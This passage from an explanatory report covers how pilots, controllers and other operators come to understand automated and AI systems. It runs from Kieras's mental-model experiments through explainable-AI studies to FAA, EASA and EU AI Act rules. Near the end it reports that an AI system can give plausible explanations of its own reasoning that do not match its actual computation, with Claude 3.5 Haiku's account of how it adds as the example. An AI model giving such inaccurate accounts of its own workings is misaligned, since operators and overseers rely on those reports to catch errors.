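| Correct responses after a week | 78% | 71% |
| Average time to carry out a taught procedure | 16.8 seconds | 20.1 seconds |
| Used a short cut when one existed, after a week | 48% | 16% |

The diagram helped most with procedures that made sense only in terms of the hidden parts, such as switching to the other accumulator when one failed. The rote group took more than twice as long to learn this switch for each accumulator, but on seven of the ten procedures the two groups' learning times did not differ significantly.

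Studying the diagram took 19 minutes on average and, with only ten procedures to learn, saved less than 13 minutes of later training. However, people who studied it remembered the procedures better and could improve on them.

Both groups did badly on one fault. The phasers had failed, but the main accumulator's light was on, so there was no point in trying the other accumulator. A week after training, only 11 per cent of the diagram group and 21 per cent of the rote group responded correctly. Most people tried the second accumulator anyway, including those who had studied the diagram and could have worked out that this was useless. The diagram group was also more prone to report the device as broken without ever pressing the firing button, which made up 28 per cent of its errors, against 5 per cent of the rote group's.

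In a second experiment, ten people had to work out the procedures for themselves. The five with the diagram got the light to flash in about seven actions, almost the minimum for the method they chose. Four of the five without it needed 26 actions on average to find a method that takes five. When faults appeared, the group without the diagram tried 23 actions per fault in the first round, while the group with it tried nine. By the third round, the group without the diagram was down to eight, so practice had closed the gap for faults they had already encountered.

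*The Role of Prior Knowledge in Operating Equipment From Written Instructions* (Kieras, 1985) reports that people without the diagram tended to think the panel was unreliable and capricious, and that some suspected the experimenter of tricking them. Pilots of the 737 MAX could find the cut-off switch under its control column just as capricious.

### Which knowledge helped

Any of the several kinds of information in the diagram and story might have produced the benefit. Kieras (1984), in *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model for a Simple Device*, separated them by giving each of 30 people one of four sets of materials. Two groups learned how the controls, lights and components were connected, one with the *Star Trek* story and one without it. A third group got a story about antimatter, dilithium crystals and "energon rings", with a test on it, but nothing about the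 controls. The fourth group got neither. The table gives the average number of actions people in each group tried before reaching the right result.

| | Without the story | With the story |
|---|---|---|
| Not told how the controls were connected | 24.3 | 17.7 |
| Told how the controls were connected | 6.3 | 6.3 |

Only the connections had a statistically reliable effect. Participants took an average of 21 actions without them and six with them. These averages are uncertain because Kieras had discarded the data of nine other participants, some of whom had not understood the instructions, but that probably doesn't explain such a large difference.

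To show how a person could use such knowledge, Kieras wrote a program of about 50 rules that operated the panel from the diagram alone. It traced a path for the power from the source to the phasers, listed the switch settings that would open it, and set the switches accordingly. If the light did not flash, the program used the other lights to work out which component had failed and looked for another path. It predicted reasonably well when people would pause to think.

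Kieras concluded that a machine's workings should be explained to its users only if the explanation is specific enough for them to infer what to do, and if inferring it is better than memorising it. The steps for using a telephone are so easy to memorise that inferring them is no better. Basic electronics theory is often not specific enough, even for repair technicians, because they usually find a faulty module by tracing how signals pass between modules, and Ohm's law does not help them do that.

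By these criteria, a 737 pilot should know that the left-hand sensors feed the captain's displays, but need not know how a sensor turns an angle into a voltage. This fits Heymann and Degani's minimal user models. The experiments support the idea only indirectly, because the panel was far simpler than an autopilot, it did not change modes by itself, and the participants had no other tasks.

General expertise can even get in the way. In another experiment, Kieras let people choose how much of the instructions to read before operating a device. This often saved time with familiar devices, but with unfamiliar ones it could make people 39 to 71 per cent slower than those who followed a plain list of steps. Many electronics experts evidently felt they understood a laboratory stimulator well enough to use it after reading only what the task was. They plugged a lamp into the wrong socket and then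 spent a long time trying to make it work.

### A tutor built from the autopilot's software

Pilots' training materials often leave out the specific rules that Kieras's criteria would favour. Aviation Today's *Reducing Mode Errors Through Design* (2005) reports that a NASA study of the MD-11 airliner found 289 rules for changes between vertical modes, and that the training material included fewer than half of them.

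Sherry and colleagues built a tutor from a real autopilot's software to teach such rules. It runs in a web browser and shows a working copy of the mode control panel and the main flight display. In a typical exercise, the aircraft is level at 5,000 feet and a controller clears it to 6,000. The pilot has to select the right action from a list, predict which mode annunciation will appear, and name the goal the autopilot will then pursue. The program marks each answer immediately. The exercise then continues to 5,600 feet, where the aircraft is close to levelling off and the vertical speed wheel may have a different effect.

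At first, the tutor adds information that the real cockpit lacks. A label beside each control describes what that control would do in the aircraft's current situation. The display also marks the region where the autopilot will begin to level off. As the pilot improves, the tutor gradually removes this help, so the pilot learns to recognise the same situations from the ordinary instruments.

Because the exercises come from the software itself, they can include rare conditions that a manual's author might overlook. Pilots could also repeat them between flights, which would address Javaux's point that people forget exceptions they seldom meet. But Sherry and colleagues described the tutor before they had tested it. They planned to compare airline pilots trained with the tutor to others trained with the existing manuals, measuring how well each group chose actions and predicted the autopilot's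 behaviour. This is the right comparison because it would test prediction directly instead of asking pilots whether they felt better informed.

Even if a tutor of this kind succeeded, its rules would apply to only one autopilot, and someone would have to revise them when the software changed. They also would not teach a pilot to recognise when the autopilot is acting on a false reading.

### Letting pilots look for the fault

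In 2024, researchers at Delft University of Technology tested a way of teaching pilots to deal with such failures. They recruited 45 Dutch general aviation pilots who could fly on instruments but had not trained on an airliner type. After a short lesson on how the autopilot worked, the pilots spent two hours in a full-motion simulator of a light twin-engined aircraft. They learned one autopilot function at a time, and after each one, something it depended on failed.

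One such failure was a blocked pitot tube, the probe that measures the pressure of the oncoming air. With the tube blocked, the indicated airspeed rises as the aircraft climbs, whatever the real speed is. Flight level change mode relies on indicated airspeed, so it becomes unreliable, but vertical speed and altitude hold modes do not use it and still work. A pilot who knows which sensor feeds which mode can therefore keep using most of the automation.

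The researchers divided the pilots into three groups of 15. Before each exercise, the first group heard what the fault was and what to do about it. The second group had to work this out for themselves. The third did too, but an instructor gave them two hints, such as asking whether they had looked at the other screen. Everyone then flew the same exercise again, knowing the answer.

In the test, each pilot made six flights, four of them with failures that nobody had practised. Those who had explored with hints diagnosed 74 per cent of the faults correctly, compared with 51 per cent for those who had explored without hints and 49 per cent for those who had been given the answers. The advantage was about the same for new faults as for practised ones, which suggests that the pilots given hints had learned a way of reasoning and not just a set of solutions.

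The groups' scores on a multiple-choice exam about the autopilot did not differ significantly. An airline using only such an exam would have concluded that the training method made no difference. The groups also reported similar mental effort during the test, so the better diagnosis did not seem to require extra effort.

The benefit for flying the aircraft was less clear. Both exploring groups took about two minutes on average to find the best remaining autopilot mode, compared with about two and a half for the group given the answers, but the advantage of the group with hints fell just short of statistical significance. The typical pilot in the group with hints and the typical pilot given the answers both solved five of the six problems in time. Pilots may be able to choose a mode that works without knowing what has failed, and those who do know may still choose slowly.

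The test came straight after the training, so it does not show what pilots would remember a year later. The participants were not airline pilots, and two hours was too short for some of them to become competent with the autopilot. Other research supports the general idea. Keith and Frese combined 24 studies in 2008 and found that people who explored a task and were encouraged to make errors did better on average. Hints also mattered in the Delft study, probably because without them a beginner can search for a long time and never find the principle the exercise is meant to teach.

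### Showing what the automation will do next

If labels on a tutor's screen help a trainee see what a control will do, putting something similar in the aircraft seems reasonable. In *Plan B for Eliminating Mode Confusion*, Mumaw (2021) proposes an "interpreter" display, a separate screen that airlines could add to existing aircraft. It would show in simple graphics what the automation is doing and will do next, so pilots would no longer have to recall what a mode does from a short label.

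Such a display would help most where the same entry can lead to different results, such as when a pilot climbing through 9,000 feet selects 8,000. A line showing the predicted path would either bend down or continue upwards, so the pilot could see what the aircraft would do without knowing the hidden reference altitude.

Mumaw calls this plan B because the obvious plan, a better main interface, has made little progress. According to him, a handful of redesigned interfaces removed or reduced pilots' confusion and errors, but the interfaces in the newest airliners have changed little. He blames economics, because manufacturers want pilots to move between old and new versions of an aircraft on the same qualification, and a new interface requires more training and raises the risk of certification problems. Boeing had similar reasons for keeping MCAS out of the 737 MAX manual. Mumaw's own display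 had been through only initial evaluation, so the case for it depends largely on the results of those earlier redesigns.

Pilots can read a display faster and still be wrong about what the aircraft will do, so workload and viewing time are not enough to judge a display. In one trial of a modified mode display, 12 pilots and eight aerospace engineers reported a lower workload and looked at the display for shorter periods. Etherington, Kramer and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of onboard system state and path awareness technologies during transport operations*, used a broader set of measures. They had pilots fly a NASA simulator with a predicted-path display called "Automation Does What?" and compared it with a flight deck modelled on the Boeing 787's. They recorded the aircraft's behaviour and the pilots' eye movements as well as their opinions. Researchers can use such records to check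 whether pilots look at a display in time and act on it correctly, as well as whether they like it.

Predictions can also mislead. *Simulation Study of Technology for Predicted Flight Deck Alerting of Energy* (2020) examined displays that predict an aircraft's energy, meaning its combination of height and speed, including when controllers changed their instructions late in the approach. The predictions sometimes added to pilots' confusion because they were based on uncertain information and it was unclear how far ahead they could be trusted. For example, if a controller changes the route and the crew has not yet entered the change, the display may show a precise path that the aircraft will no longer fly. A faulty sensor could also lead to a prediction that looks precise but is wrong.

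More information can also hinder operators. One laboratory experiment compared five screens for operating a device, some with a model of its workings and some with prompts for the procedure. The people who saw only the device were fastest and made the fewest errors, although the researchers had expected the prompts to produce the fastest and most accurate work. Kieras's second criterion would predict this result for a device that people can learn to operate without an explanation.

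### Controllers watching two computer agents

Displays of this kind have begun to appear in research on AI for air traffic control. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) report what controllers said as they watched two programs, neither of them a language model, direct traffic in a simulated sector. Hawk follows rules and decides one instruction at a time, while Falcon searches for the best set of plans for many aircraft at once.

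When a controller selected an aircraft, the screen highlighted the other aircraft that the program treated as relevant because they might come too close to it. For Falcon, the screen also showed the planned paths. The researchers chose this information after talking to controllers, who already think about traffic in these terms.

The highlighting let the controllers find mistakes in Hawk's judgement. They could see that Hawk was being too cautious when it treated one aircraft as relevant because a faster one was behind it. The difference in speed was only 12 knots, which a controller called "basically nothing". At that rate the faster aircraft would take five minutes to gain one nautical mile, and the required separation is five miles or 1,000 feet of height.

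In another case, Hawk kept giving headings to an aircraft that could have returned to its own navigation. The controllers could see that something was wrong, but said they did not understand the reason. Although Falcon showed them more than Hawk did, they found it harder to follow because its plan for each aircraft depended on its plans for all the others.

The controllers' trust depended more on how well the programs controlled traffic than on how much the screen revealed. One controller described growing more negative each time a program failed to plan early for a pair of aircraft. This is a good sign, because operators should trust a system less when it performs badly. The findings rest on spoken comments, and Procter and colleagues call them preliminary. No comparison group watched the same traffic with the highlighting turned off, so it is unclear how many of these mistakes experienced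 controllers would have noticed anyway.

Other explanations are based on the program's calculations rather than on how the controller works. Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, trained a small neural network to steer one aircraft around a circular no-fly zone by turning left or right five degrees at a time. They explained its choices with a saliency map, here a bar chart showing how sensitive the network's score for its preferred action was to each input. When the aircraft was near the zone, the bars for the zone's position were the tallest.

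Mehmeti and colleagues write that such charts increase trust, but they did not show them to any controllers. It is hard to see how a controller would use one. The bars show the size of each influence but not its direction, so they do not indicate whether the aircraft will turn left or right. The zone also seems to have stayed in the same place throughout, in which case the chart shows how the network would react to a change that was absent from its training. The explanation does not meet Kieras's first criterion because it is not specific enough for anyone to infer the next action.

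### When explanations make people agree

*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explanations help people catch an AI system's errors. The system checks a drone's network traffic and flight data for signs of a cyberattack. The researchers divided 57 people with experience in AI or machine learning into three equal groups. Everyone judged the same 20 verdicts, 14 of them right and six wrong.

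The first group saw only the verdicts. The second had a dashboard whose panels showed, for example, which measurements had pushed the system towards its verdict, what changes would have led to a different verdict, and what happened when the user changed a value. The third could ask questions in ordinary language, and a language model, Llama 3.1, answered them using the same underlying results. The researchers deliberately included wrong verdicts given with high confidence and correct ones given with low confidence, so users could not rely on the system's stated confidence to tell whether it was right.

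Participants recorded a judgement before using the explanations and another afterwards. This allowed the researchers to calculate how often people held on to a correct judgement when the system was wrong:

self-reliance = correct judgements kept / correct judgements made at first, counting only cases where the system was wrong.

| | No explanation | Dashboard | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final judgement agreed with the system | 74% | 86% | 89% |
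| Self-reliance | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Final judgement correct | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Both kinds of explanation improved accuracy, but accuracy alone overstates their success. A person who accepted all 20 verdicts without reading anything would have been right 70 per cent of the time. The conversation group did hardly better than that, and almost always gave up a correct judgement when the system contradicted it.

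They also rated their explanations more useful than the dashboard group did (4.10 against 3.90) and their own understanding higher (3.78 against 3.68), while trust ratings were nearly equal. These differences are small, and the gap in accuracy between the two groups could easily be due to chance. The fall in self-reliance is much larger, and a designer relying on the ratings would have expected an improvement instead.

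Accuracy can rise while people catch fewer errors, as an invented example shows. Suppose someone working without explanations accepts ten of the system's 14 right verdicts and rejects three of its six wrong ones, which makes 13 correct judgements, or 65 per cent. With explanations, the same person accepts every verdict and scores 14, or 70 per cent, but catches none of the errors. This is a worse result, despite the higher score, if the wrong verdicts include a missed attack on a drone.

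### Why a good explanation can hide a bad verdict

The explanations in this experiment may have been accurate. Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the measurements named in an explanation affected the verdict by replacing them with other realistic values and checking how far the system's probability for its original verdict fell. An explanation can pass this test even when the verdict is wrong, because it can still correctly describe how the system reached that verdict.

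An explanation of this kind also mostly lists the evidence that pushed the system towards its verdict, so the reader sees a coherent case for that verdict even when it is wrong. To find the flaw, the reader needs knowledge from outside the system, such as what the drone's normal traffic looks like. The air traffic controllers had such knowledge and could dismiss a closing speed of 12 knots at a glance. Nguyen and colleagues chose their participants for experience with AI, which helps less in judging whether a radio signal is suspicious. Experienced drone operators might have kept more of their correct judgements.

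Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the conversation may have made matters worse by turning scattered numbers into a smooth account in which the uncertainty was harder to notice, but they did not test this separately. When a chatbot explains its own answer, there is also a risk that its written reasoning does not describe how it reached that answer.

A study can detect this kind of misplaced trust if it includes cases where the system is wrong, scores them separately from cases where it is right, and has a comparison group without explanations. Recording people's judgements before and after they see an explanation shows whether they corrected a wrong answer or abandoned a right one. To measure understanding, researchers can ask participants to predict what the system will do with a new case, as Sherry and colleagues planned to do with pilots. A questionnaire about trust cannot replace these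 measures, because people who trust a system for good reasons may give the same answers as people who trust it too much.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that future interfaces should make people stop and check the evidence before they accept a verdict, an approach known as cognitive forcing. Their results give some reason for caution about the simplest version, which is to have people record their own judgement first. The participants had already done this before they opened the explanations, and most of those who had correctly disagreed with the system still changed their minds. Asking operators to find raw data that would count against the verdict might work better, but an operator with hundreds of alerts a day may not have time.

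## What the rules require operators to be told

Regulators as well as manufacturers decide what operators learn about a system. Aviation authorities set conditions that a flight deck must meet before an aircraft can enter service, and the European Union is introducing conditions for AI systems in many other fields. These rules cover how a system behaves and what its operators need for their work, but they do not entitle a pilot to read the software.

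### Predictable behaviour instead of published software

The main US rule on cockpit equipment is section 25.1302 of the federal aviation regulations, *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew*. It covers equipment that pilots use from their seats, and it has four requirements:

- Pilots must have the controls and information they need for their tasks.
- The controls and information must be clear and easy to reach in time, and must make pilots aware of the effects of their actions where safety depends on it.
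- The equipment's "operationally-relevant behavior" must be predictable and unambiguous, and must allow pilots to intervene.
- As far as practicable, the equipment must help pilots manage the kinds of error that anyone could reasonably expect in service.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has almost the same wording in provision CS 25.1302 of its certification code. The United States adopted its version in 2013, partly to remove regulatory differences, according to the US Department of Transportation's notice of the final rule.

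The FAA (2013) explained the rule in an advisory circular of the same name, *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew*. According to the circular, pilots should know enough about what a system will do in foreseeable circumstances to operate it safely. The FAA distinguishes this from the system's "functional logic", much of which it thinks pilots neither know nor need to know. Muilenburg defended leaving MCAS out of the manual on similar grounds, but under the FAA's guidance a system's behaviour must still be predictable to pilots, whatever the manufacturer leaves out.

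An autopilot seems to fail that test if it may either descend or keep climbing when a pilot at 9,000 feet selects 8,000. The circular also recommends that the way to leave an autopilot mode be the same for every mode, which it was not for the pilots who could not get out of approach mode. But their aircraft was older than the rule, and the circular is only advice, so a manufacturer can show compliance another way if the FAA agrees.

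When pilots supervise automation, the FAA wants displays that let them answer three questions: "What is it doing?", "What is it trying to do?" and "What is it going to do next?" These are close to Wiener's three questions, except that "What is it trying to do?" replaces "Why is it doing that?" The new question is easier to answer with a display, because a target altitude fits on a screen and the rule behind a mode change may not.

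One gap in the rule is that manufacturers may assume a crew who have trained on the equipment and passed their checks. Behaviour that would baffle a newcomer can therefore count as predictable if training covers it. But section 25.1302 does not govern training, and airline courses often omit the exceptions, as earlier sections described, so a manufacturer can meet the rule by assuming knowledge that pilots are never taught.

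The other gap is that the requirement for predictable behaviour does not cover what the FAA calls "automatic systems", which run with little or no human interaction. The FAA's examples are engine control computers and yaw dampers, which reduce the aircraft's side-to-side swaying. Other parts of the regulations do apply to these systems. MCAS also ran by itself and had no switch of its own, so a manufacturer could argue that a similar function belongs in this category.

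### What Congress added in 2020

After the MCAS accidents, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The Act requires makers of transport category aircraft, which include airliners, to give the FAA several kinds of safety information:

- the design, purpose and failure modes of any system that operates a safety-critical flight function, or changes the flight path or airspeed, without a command from the crew
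- the same details for the autopilot and autothrottle, along with their mode annunciations
- any failure or operating condition that the maker expects to have hazardous or catastrophic results
- any handling fault that would break the rules if software did not correct it
- safety assessments of these systems, and of others whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic.

MCAS would have qualified for several reasons. The duty applies even when the FAA has delegated the certification work to the manufacturer's employees. The manufacturer must also report later changes that would materially alter what it submitted. Under this rule, Boeing would have had to tell the FAA about the stronger version of MCAS in 2016. A company that knowingly breaks these requirements faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

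Pilots get only part of this information. The FAA must ensure that flight manuals cover each system that acts without a crew command, describing how it operates and what to do when it fails or behaves abnormally. The Act does not name the autopilot and autothrottle in this requirement, so the FAA may receive information about their failure modes that the manual omits.

The Act doesn't specify how detailed the description must be. A short paragraph on MCAS might have satisfied it without mentioning that the function relied on a single sensor, though even that would have been better than no description. The Act stops an entire function from being left out of the manual the way MCAS was, but manufacturers and regulators still have to decide which details pilots need.

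### EASA's levels of AI

Section 25.1302 works best when engineers can state a system's rules and then judge which of them matter to a pilot. With a trained neural network, they have no such list. EASA set out how it might approve such systems in a concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, whose second issue appeared in March 2024. It sorts AI systems by the role they leave to people:

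| Level | Who decides and acts | EASA's example | What the user needs explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | A person, with better information | Detecting other aircraft visually | Nothing beyond existing requirements |
| 1B | A person, with suggestions from the system | Recommending a diversion or a route | Enough to decide whether to follow the suggestion |
| 2A | The system can carry out tasks allocated to it in advance, under a person's oversight | Configuring an aircraft for its approach | Feedback on what the system decides and does |
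| 2B | A person and the system, sharing tasks flexibly | A virtual co-pilot for a single pilot | Enough to discuss a plan and disagree |
| 3A | The system, though a person can override it | One person on the ground managing several drones | Enough to know when to override |
| 3B | The system alone | Fully autonomous flight | Nothing, because there is no user |

A paper EASA (2026) presented that September to a conference of aviation authorities also lists a Level 0, for systems that process information without any link to a decision.

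The levels classify systems by how much authority they have, so a Level 1B assistant could contain a larger and less readable network than a Level 3 drone. EASA also considers how serious a failure would be. Aviation engineers assign software an assurance level, and the highest, A, is for software whose failure could be catastrophic. EASA will not initially accept neural networks and similar components at the two highest assurance levels, because it has little experience of checking them.

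EASA distinguishes two kinds of explainability. Developers, certification staff and accident investigators need detail about a model's inner workings to find its errors, biases and limits, and they can take weeks to study it. Pilots and controllers need operational explainability, EASA's term for understandable, reliable and relevant information on how the system produced its result, given in the right amount and at the right time.

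### What an explanation to a pilot should contain

EASA's standard for relevance is practical. An explanation is relevant if the person receiving it can use it to judge whether the system's decision or action is appropriate. The concept paper suggests six things that it could include:

- the goal behind the recommendation
- the assumptions and context of the system's training
- how the system usually reasons, such as the weight it gives each factor
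- which features of the present situation it took into account
- any trade-off it made, for example between cost and risk
- the sources of its data.

A manufacturer need not include all of these suggestions, but it has to choose a level of detail that suits the task, the urgency and the pilot's experience. In an emergency, a pilot may have no time for an explanation until afterwards. EASA also counts what pilots learn in training as "latent" explainability, since they can use it to work out for themselves why the system acted as it did. For this to work, the training has to cover the exceptions, as it does for a conventional autopilot.

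EASA also wants manufacturers to consider how much pilots trust the system, because a trusting pilot might accept a shorter explanation. This seems risky, because a pilot who trusts the system too much needs more opportunity to notice a mistake, and a shorter explanation would provide less.

Another objective requires the manufacturer to ensure each explanation is valid. The concept paper gives no method for this, although it does for most of the neighbouring objectives. That is a serious omission, because a system can produce a plausible explanation that does not match its computation, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it described how it adds. Two further objectives are easier to meet. Pilots should learn what to do when the system reports low confidence or conditions outside its limits, and should get a warning in time when the system is no longer safe to use.

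### From guidance to proposed rules

The concept paper is guidance, though EASA can apply it to individual certification projects. On 10 November 2025 the agency issued Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, the first step towards binding requirements. According to EASA's summary, the notice contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI and responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes it as the first stage of a longer rulemaking task.

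The proposal covers Level 1 systems, which assist people, and Level 2 systems, which work with them. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that it would not allow a certified system to keep learning in service. Developers would have to train an update separately and introduce it through a controlled process. Airlines would therefore not face the unannounced changes that users of commercial chatbots do.

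Public comments closed in March 2026. By September, EASA had not yet published its responses, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper, which adds Level 3 and more techniques, and took comments until 12 August. By late 2026, EASA has detailed guidance and a draft, but no final rule on what an AI system must explain to a pilot.

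### Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest requirements to "high-risk" systems. These include AI for purposes such as hiring and credit decisions, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. Article 13 concerns what the provider, the company that develops the system or puts it on the market, must tell the deployer. A high-risk system must be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that cover, among other things:

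- the system's purpose, the accuracy the provider found in testing, and what could reduce it
- known or foreseeable risks, including those from misuse that the provider could anticipate
- any technical means the system has of explaining its output
- the input data it needs and, where appropriate, relevant information about its training data
- measures for human oversight, and help with interpreting the output
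- planned changes, maintenance, and how to collect the system's logs.

Article 14 concerns the people who oversee the system while it is in use. The provider must enable them to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and to stop the system safely.

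Most of this is what Liao and Vaughan call functional understanding, rather than mechanistic understanding. Neither article requires the provider to explain the procedure a network follows internally, which would be impossible for most large models. Several requirements also apply only "where applicable" or "as appropriate", so a provider has room to decide that a particular explanation is unnecessary.

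CERRE's *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High Risk AI Systems* (2025) attributes much of the difficulty to the Act's breadth. The same wording has to work for many technologies and uses, so it is hard to derive criteria that are both general and useful. Technical standards could make the requirements more specific, but they are late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

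This delay is one reason the EU postponed the requirements. The amending law, EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dates from 8 July 2026, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that it was published on 24 July. Articles 13 and 14 will now apply to the listed uses, such as hiring, from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

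Pilots gain no direct right to information about cockpit equipment on either date. The Act leaves aviation to the aviation authorities, and Article 108 requires them to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when they write certain rules. The 2026 law extends this duty by adding the same paragraph to seven articles of the EU's aviation regulation, and it leaves aviation's existing approval and enforcement system in place (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*). A duty to take requirements into account is weaker than a duty to comply with them, so what pilots are told will depend on the rules EASA writes. By contrast, an airline that used AI to screen applicants for pilots' jobs would be an ordinary deployer under the Act.

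### A cockpit assistant that recommends an airport

Suppose an airliner has a hydraulic fault that lengthens its landing distance, and a passenger has chest pains. One airport is 15 minutes away and another is 25. An assistant built on a neural network recommends the more distant one. The captain, who makes the decision, sees three reasons on the screen: a runway 800 metres longer, less crosswind, and a large hospital nearby.

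This example is invented, but similar products are being developed. Ryan reports that FOR-DEC AI, a system that helps crews compare options and identify uncertainty, was one of ten finalists in a competition EASA held in September 2026. Its maker, Kairós Aeroespacial, says that the pilot still makes the decisions and that the crew can trace the system's reasoning.

Section 25.1302 would apply if the manufacturer installed the assistant in the flight deck, but its wording would not cover an assistant that the pilot ran on a portable tablet. The section's predictability requirement is awkward for a system like this, because pilots would hardly need the assistant if they could always predict which airport it would choose. They can reasonably expect to predict which factors it considers, when it updates its advice, and how it behaves when data are missing.

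The 2020 Act would add little, because the assistant never moves a control or changes the aircraft's path. The Act's requirement for the manual would not apply. The FAA would receive a safety assessment if the maker concluded that a failure could have hazardous or catastrophic results.

Under EASA's classification, this is a Level 1B system, the first level at which a pilot needs a specific explanation. The table shows roughly what each party would receive. Its last column treats the assistant as an ordinary high-risk system, although the AI Act would apply to it only through aviation rules.

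| | US rules | EASA's AI guidance | AI Act, if it applied directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Clear controls and the information needed for the task | Reasons for the advice, possibly with sources and trade-offs, and a warning outside safe conditions | The means to understand its limits, interpret its advice and reject it |
| Airline | Manuals from the manufacturer | Material for training and procedures | Instructions covering accuracy, risks, oversight and logs |
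| Regulator | Evidence that trained pilots can use it safely, and in some cases a safety assessment | Evidence on the training data, testing and limits, and explanations for specialists | Technical documentation |

The guidance would help the captain most if the manufacturer followed EASA's suggestion about sources. If the screen showed that the wind report for the nearer airport was 50 minutes old, the captain could ask air traffic control for a new one. The captain might then find that the crosswind had dropped and choose the nearer airport, without knowing anything about the network.

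The pilot, the airline and the regulator would not know the procedure the network uses to rank airports, even if the manufacturer gave them every weight. They would not know exactly how it had learned to balance ten extra minutes for the passenger against 800 metres of runway. They also could not be sure that the three reasons on the screen were the ones that determined this recommendation, unless someone found a reliable way to check.

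They would also not know how the assistant would respond in every situation. If it used just 20 inputs with ten possible values each, there would be 10²⁰ combinations. At a million tests a second, trying them all would take about three million years. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) states that no finite set of tests can certify correct behaviour across a complete, potentially large range of inputs, and describes mathematical proof as one response. A program called Reluplex proved ten properties of early neural networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system.

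A proof of this kind could show that the assistant never recommends a runway shorter than the aircraft needs. Conventional software could enforce the same limit by checking each recommendation before it reached the screen. Either method would rule out that dangerous mistake, but not a poor choice between two usable airports.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, would set a stricter condition. In Halldale's article, it calls "black box" systems unsuitable for safety-critical use if people cannot understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. Taken literally, this would exclude the assistant, because nobody can follow its processing. EASA accepts that people may not always be able to explain how a system works internally, and would manage the remaining risk in other ways, such as limiting how critical the system can be.

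Those limits depend on someone correctly judging the consequences of bad advice. The manufacturer could argue that a wrong recommendation is a minor problem because the captain will notice and reject it. Boeing's hazard rating for MCAS relied on a similar assumption. A suitable test of the assistant would be to give crews some wrong recommendations with convincing explanations, under the workload of a real diversion, and count how many they reject.
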